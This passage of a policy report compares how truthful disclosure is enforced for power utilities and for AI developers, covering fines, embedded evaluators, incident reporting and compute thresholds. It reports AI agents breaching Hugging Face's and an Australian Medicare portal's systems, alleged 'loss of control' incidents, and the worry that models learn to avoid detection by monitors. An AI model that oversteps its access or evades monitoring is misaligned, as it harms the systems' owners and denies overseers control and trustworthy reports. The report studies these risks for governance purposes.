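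A developer can lose far more from a delayed release than from a fine. Suppose reporting a dangerous test result would delay a release and cost the developer $100 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not deter the developer from hiding the result. If the developer had a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, which would deter it if the chance of having to pay were above about 17 percent.

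Exaggeration is mainly a matter for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what US companies tell investors. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle SEC findings that they had made false or misleading claims about their use of AI. *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026), by the law firm Gesmer Updegrove, reports that the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters on 30 October 2026 that the agency was monitoring AI companies' disclosures.

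The new concern is more about money than about what models can do. Gesmer Updegrove describes a hypothetical technology company that invests $5 billion in an AI start-up, which spends much of it on the investor's own cloud services. The investor can report that revenue correctly and still mislead shareholders by omission if they don't realise its own money paid for the sales. Gesmer Updegrove stresses that such deals are not improper in themselves and accuses no particular company.

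Investor law could still make capability reports more honest. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn that lawyers and regulators may now compare every safety filing with what a company tells its investors, customers and the public. A developer might tell investors that its model outperforms professional hackers, but tell California that it adds little to the risk of a cyberattack. Both statements could be true if the model's safeguards work well, but the developer would have to explain the difference in court.

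### Where outside testers agreed

METR has mostly agreed with OpenAI about how dangerous its models are. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol does not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, the highest in OpenAI's safety framework. It also found that an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was a low-risk, incremental improvement, and estimated that model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

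This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR did not reach all of its conclusions independently. Its own test could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. In 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Anthropic's models would commit sabotage, but it was commenting on evidence that Anthropic had selected and did not build its own case.

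In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of AI systems that automate AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions unreliably. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research greatly before fully automating it.

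METR learned more than it could have from Anthropic's public report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the additional material it had: five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR objected that Anthropic argued badly, not that it reported a false number. A bad argument is misreporting only if Anthropic knew the evidence was too weak for its conclusion.

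Outsiders have also found problems that the developers had missed. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and in October 2026 METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. A developer that had read such a report would be knowingly withholding a weakness if it left it out of its next risk assessment.

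### Incidents that developers report late

Accidents can reveal capabilities that no test had measured. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had compromised Hugging Face's systems, other cases became known, including the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had been breached, and reported it to Australia on 10 September.

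The gap was therefore between 10 and 40 days. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to work out which agents were involved and what they had seen, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. The notice was late by the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois set for serious AI incidents. Whether it was late by California's 15-day limit depends on when in August OpenAI found out. These deadlines are only a comparison, because the state laws define incidents narrowly.

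All 50 US states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data, according to CNA. A bill in Congress would go further by requiring AI developers to report attempts by their models to evade human oversight, even if no one was harmed.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The incidents would be evidence of misreporting only if OpenAI had to report them and did not.

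A developer can report every incident it detects and still understate how often its model misbehaves. OpenAI told METR about several cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved inside the company. This reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. If a later model produced far fewer incidents, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR says that testing a model just before release can't settle whether this has happened, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

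### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. METR and Redwood Research had already seen how much access matters when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

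On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors for a pilot. The table shows the main arrangements.

| Evaluator | Where | Task | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six people with access similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
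| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, test records and monitoring records from that run |
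| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | "Deep access", with few details; works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator. The ban on seeing model architecture could make compute reports harder to check, because counting operations starts from the number of parameters. METR might have to work from chip records instead.

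OpenAI has not yet kept the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of that promise. OpenAI itself tied the pilot to the White House accord, which requires less than Altman pledged. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine isn't neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote itself.

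Critics object most to the limits on talking to staff. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

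Her complaint is reasonable. Power plant owners and AI developers can both keep a formal report consistent with the records they hand over. Keeping thousands of casual messages consistent with it is much harder, which is also why a company would hesitate to let outsiders read them. An employee who doubts a test result is unlikely to say so through a process that alerts the employer.

### What evaluators may publish

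METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR says the teams checked only for confidential information and that their review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

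Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

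Anthropic gives some outside evaluators more freedom to publish than others. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public, but without revealing what was removed. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access need its approval to publish.

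At OpenAI, Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential. It lets readers know that OpenAI withheld a fact, even though they still won't learn the fact itself.

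Developers have a legitimate reason to want redactions. An evaluator who works at several companies could carry secrets between them, and outsiders' security can fail. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the same detail can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk, and the developer is the first to decide which details to protect.

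### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic chose Accenture, a consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly, an arrangement much like the one that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). In an open letter published in September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, said that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

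Nonprofit evaluators avoid some of this by raising their own money. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But donors can have stakes in AI companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 percent of its revenue in 2025 came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations.

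*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that evaluators and developers share funders and staff. One of its examples is the head of the evaluator Guidelight, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. The sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), criticises the Forum's independence standard because the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These ties give evaluators reasons to be lenient, but they don't show that evaluators have been lenient, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report is some evidence against a general bias.

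Better evidence of leniency comes from METR itself. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says the need for good relations with companies affected its decisions. It let companies leave the exercise silently, rarely contested their redactions and in some cases held back an unflattering claim. METR also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents influenced how it drafted its report on the Hugging Face investigation.

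An evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to be polite, no matter who pays it. METR did not depend on fees for this work, so pooled funding would not have removed this pressure. Illinois's compulsory audits will not remove it either, because developers will choose their auditors.

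## How utility reporting and AI disclosure compare

PJM's market monitor reviews every power plant's fuel cost policy, whether or not the owner likes its findings. Most AI evaluators work by invitation. That is one of several differences that affect how far anyone can trust a firm's report:

| | Power plants | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| How often they report | Often daily | Mostly when they release a model or have an incident; some summaries every three months |
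| Independent readings | Output meters, public gas prices, suppliers' invoices | Chip sales, cloud bills and electricity meters, which give rough limits on compute |
| Similar firms | Many for gas plants, few or none for networks | A handful |
| Definitions | Mostly settled, except for opportunity cost | Still changing for both compute and capabilities |
| What the regulator may demand | Records, calculations and physical tests | Records and model access in the EU; much less in the US states |
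| Repaying the harm | Usually possible for overcharges, but not for blackouts | Possible for some financial losses, but not for mass casualties |

### What makes a false report easier to catch

If a regulator audits 1 percent of reports at random, a plant owner who files daily has a 97 percent chance of being audited at least once in a year, while a developer that files two reports a year has a 2 percent chance. To give the developer the same 97 percent chance, the regulator would have to audit 83 percent of its reports. That might still be manageable, because Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten. If ten companies each filed two reports a year, the regulator would do about 17 audits a year.

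Independent measurements of AI training may become less useful. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could follow progress from outside when developers improved their models mainly by pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. This was possible because more pretraining required more chips and electricity and improved models fairly predictably. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which does better on many tasks when it has longer to compute an answer. Its much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. A regulator could not have foreseen either ability by measuring electricity use at the training site.

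The definition of training compute has also been changing. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, pretraining once took roughly 99 percent of a model's training compute, but by 2025 observers thought later training took 10 to 20 percent. If pretraining used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, increasing later training from 1 to 20 percent of the total would raise the total from 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, to 1.13 × 10^25, above it. Leaving out later training was once a trivial error, but it could now decide whether the duties apply to a developer.

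A megawatt-hour is the same quantity every year, but AI disclosure rules may become harder to apply as models change. If a model keeps learning after its release, the compute used to serve customers might count as training. If a large model designs a more efficient small one, lawmakers will have to decide whether the large model's rules also apply to the small one.

Governments also differ in how they define the models they want to regulate. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the terms used in the 2023 executive order, the EU's AI Act and common usage do not mean the same thing. The Center for Data Innovation expects the definitions to diverge further, because the European Commission can change its threshold itself, while California's law requires only a yearly reassessment.

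Whether money can repair the damage from misreporting depends more on the harm than on the industry. When a generator overcharges, PJM can work out roughly who paid too much. A refund does little for a hospital that loses power because a plant's owner sold capacity that doesn't exist. An AI developer can pay an author whose books it secretly used as training data, but no payment makes up for an epidemic that its model helped to start. The case for checking a report before anyone relies on it, as PJM does with offers above $1,000, is stronger when the harm is more serious and permanent.

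### Whether the fines for AI developers are large enough

Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by hiding a dangerous test result, and would keep the money even if a regulator caught it. A fine would deter the developer only if the amount multiplied by the chance of being fined were at least $200 million.

| Fine | Where it could arise | Chance of the fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Maximum per violation in California; first violation in New York or Illinois | No chance is high enough |
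| $3 million | Maximum for later violations in New York or Illinois | No chance is high enough |
| $60 million | EU maximum for a developer with a turnover of $2 billion | No chance is high enough |
| $300 million | A quarter of the EU maximum for a turnover of $40 billion | 67% |
| $1.2 billion | EU maximum for a turnover of $40 billion | 17%, or one in six |

California could deter this developer only by proving at least 200 separate violations and winning the maximum penalty for each. FERC's limit is also about $1 million, but it applies to each day of each violation, so a lie that lasted 200 days could cost a power company as much as the developer gained.

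The EU's maximum works much better against large companies, but a one-in-six chance is still hard to achieve. The Commission would reach it if it investigated half of such reports, recognised half of the false ones it investigated, and won two-thirds of the resulting cases. It would also have to impose the full 3 percent each time. For a developer with turnover below about $6.7 billion, even the full 3 percent is less than the $200 million gain.

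The calculation leaves out other consequences of lying. A developer could lose customers and staff when the truth comes out, and people harmed by the model could sue. Prosecutors can also charge the individuals who wrote the report, and managers fear prison more than a fine the company pays. But the federal crime of making a false statement covers what people tell the federal government, which no longer requires general reports from AI developers.

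An order to delay a model's release could cost a developer more than any of the American fines. If the model would earn $10 million a day, a 30-day delay would cost $300 million. ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of leading models based on unspecified criteria. Such orders would deter false reports if they were issued in response to them, but issuing them after an honest report of a dangerous result gives developers more reason to hide the next one. Unspecified criteria make this worse, because developers can't tell which results are safe to report.

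### Which tools could transfer

PJM's practice of approving a calculation method in advance would suit compute reports fairly well. A developer would have to say before training how it will measure utilisation and which activities it will count, so it could not wait for the results and pick the lower of two figures. However, the regulator would have to choose the method carefully, because developers could legally omit any work that the approved method excluded. Casper and colleagues argue that some earlier proposals, such as excluding abandoned branches of training, would let developers leave substantial parts of their work uncounted.

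AI developers also change their techniques faster than power plants do, so a case would soon arise that an approved method didn't cover. PJM had this problem with Tenaska on a day when no suitable gas trades existed. A sensible default would be to count any activity the method doesn't mention until the regulator agrees to exclude it, which would give the developer a reason to raise the question early.

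Agreeing on tests in advance could also improve capability reports. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission to train any model above a compute threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one, so it could no longer replace a hard hacking test with an easy one after seeing the results. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments are major challenges. A developer could also avoid the process by using an unapproved model internally.

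A standing monitor would need continuous access to records and the right to publish what it finds. Few institutions are ready for this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework and found that the proposal was most specific about overriding state laws and gave much less detail on measurement methods, threshold definitions and the institutions that would assess developers.

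Congress has at least one proposal for such institutions, the FRONTIER Act, which would license independent organisations to judge the safety frameworks of very large developers. They would decide whether a framework, if followed properly, would reduce catastrophic risks enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the Act. The bill would address a complaint in ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires developers' safety practices to be adequate. Checking reports for accuracy would not be enough, because a developer can honestly describe a poor safety plan.

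*A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, from the think tank CEPA, suggests an industry body that sets and enforces standards, like the one for the US electricity grid. CEPA argues that such a body could draw on the industry's own expertise and that developers might accept it as the lesser of two evils. But it acknowledges that technology giants have far more influence over legislators than small utilities do. With only five to ten leading AI companies, a few of them could end up writing the rules for their own reports.

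Reducing the penalty for self-correction works only if the ordinary penalty is large enough. In the $200 million example, a developer that expects to lose at most $1 million by staying silent will not pay more than that to confess, but a charge below $200 million leaves lying profitable. Under the EU's $1.2 billion maximum, a 25 percent chance of a fine gives silence an expected cost of $300 million, so the Commission could charge between $200 million and $300 million for a confession. The charge could be much lower for honest mistakes, such as a miscounted training run. A correction also does less good in AI once the model is released, because a developer that has published its model's parameters can't retrieve the copies, whereas a generator can correct its price the next day.

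Ofgem's menu would not transfer directly to AI, because it works by adjusting the revenue companies may collect, which AI regulators don't control. AI regulators could instead offer a choice of duties. Suppose the duties for a model above the threshold cost $20 million and a full inspection of the training records costs $2 million. A developer that claims its model is below the threshold could either pay for the inspection or accept the duties. A developer whose model is clearly below would choose the inspection, while one whose model is clearly above would gain nothing from it because the model would fail. The menu would be least useful close to the threshold, where even an inspector with all the records might be unsure which side a model falls on.

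The inspection would also expose trade secrets. Jaag assumes a confidential assessor who gives the policymaker one verified statistic and keeps the underlying records private. Such an assessor could tell the regulator only whether a training run exceeded the threshold. Jaag considers the arrangement feasible but does not estimate the cost of maintaining it.

Comparing developers with each other looks least promising, because there are few of them and the technology improves too quickly. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, compare AI training to a railway whose construction cost halves every eight months. Suppose one developer used 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, and 16 months later a rival reports using 0.95 × 10^25 for an equally capable one. At that rate of progress, the rival should need about 10^25, so its report is plausible whether or not it is true. Peer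 comparison could expose a developer that reports a hundredth of the compute others needed, but not one that underreports its own by a tenth.

### Whether AI developers are utilities

OpenAI's Sam Altman said in March 2026 that he expected people to buy intelligence "on a meter", like electricity or water, according to Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026). Such a meter would record how much customers use, but a safety regulator could not use it to learn how the developer trained the model or what the model can do.

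Political writers have used the comparison to argue for ways of regulating AI. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) argues that AI models are similar enough to electric infrastructure to be regulated as a utility. Bryson (2026), in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, also considers them utilities and wants countries to coordinate their rules by treaty because the companies operate across borders.

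Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, make the fullest case for regulating AI with the tools used for utilities. A few companies dominate the chips and cloud services that AI depends on. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that governments need not wait for the technology to settle, because this market structure is stable even though the technology changes quickly. They favour rules set in advance, such as publicly filed prices, equal access for customers and, in some cases, regulated rates, because antitrust cases take years and deal with one company at a time, while the leading firms become harder to dislodge.

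Filed prices are fairly easy to check, because every customer has an invoice to compare with the published price. Regulated rates would be harder to check. A regulator that sets prices to give a developer a reasonable return has to know the developer's costs, and the developer would gain by overstating them. This is the oldest reporting problem in the electricity industry. Many AI developers use the same chips for research, training and serving customers, so they would have plenty of room to assign costs in their favour.

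Narechania and Sitaraman also discuss structural separation, which bars a company from certain combinations of businesses. They prefer it in principle to equal-treatment rules, which require a regulator to audit a company's conduct or rely on customers who may be afraid to complain. A regulator can much more easily see whether a company owns a business it shouldn't. If cloud companies could not develop models and developers could not own data centres, an outside company would also hold records of every large training run. Separation would be a drastic way to get better compute reports, though, and companies in close partnerships might still protect each other.

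Goldstein and Salib reject the utility model because they don't think AI is a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Training the best model is very expensive, but rivals can match it about six months later at a fraction of the cost. They also argue that user data matters much less than it used to, because models now improve mainly by practising on problems that engineers build. So having more users doesn't give a big company an unbeatable advantage.

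Their strongest argument concerns innovation. They want many companies to make different bets, most of which will fail, because even experts disagree about how AI will develop. A regulator that set prices and quality standards would have to choose among those bets in advance. Temporary profits at the frontier also reward the companies that take the risk.

Some of the evidence cited for cheap imitation comes from AI companies themselves. One source is a news report of DeepSeek's statement that one of its models cost just $294,000 to train. Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3, this number may leave out the cost of earlier work, so rivals may find it harder to catch up than the number suggests.

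Even if Goldstein and Salib are right, their argument is much stronger against regulating prices than against checking reports. The generators in PJM's market compete with each other and are not natural monopolies either, but PJM still checks their costs because false offers can hurt customers. Goldstein and Salib themselves want governments to regulate AI's serious risks, such as bioweapons and cyberattacks.

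Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, thinks governments can regulate AI use domestically, but that a verification problem makes controlling its development fundamentally different from controlling earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. This objection bears directly on reporting, but it is weaker for compute reports than for reports of what a model can do, because chips and data centres are physical objects that inspectors can count.

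### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan use banking and insurance as their model instead of utilities. Financial products change quickly, so American law often places duties on the company. In their example, the law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative amount, on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one.

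A spending threshold is easier to audit than a compute threshold, and it gives developers no reason to avoid testing their models for dangerous abilities. If a law applied only to models with such abilities, a developer could escape it by not testing for them.

Company-based rules would also cover risks that no model report shows, such as poor protection against theft or an employee who sabotages the safety systems. Developers could report regularly, and before risky decisions, on any major new abilities they had found. Nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one, and more frequent reports would give the regulator more chances to catch a lie.

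A company that spends $1.5 billion might try to avoid the spending threshold by splitting into three companies that spend $500 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such a split would be obvious. Reclassifying costs would be harder to spot. A company that spends $1.05 billion could relabel $100 million of research as ordinary product development and report $950 million. This would mainly be a problem with companies near the threshold, because the largest developers spend too much for it to work.

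Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to companies that spend much less. Goldstein and Salib's account of cheap imitation makes this seem more likely. If a company can match a leading model six months later for a small fraction of the cost, it could have the same dangerous abilities while spending far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure, which would help even against a developer that had never filed a report.
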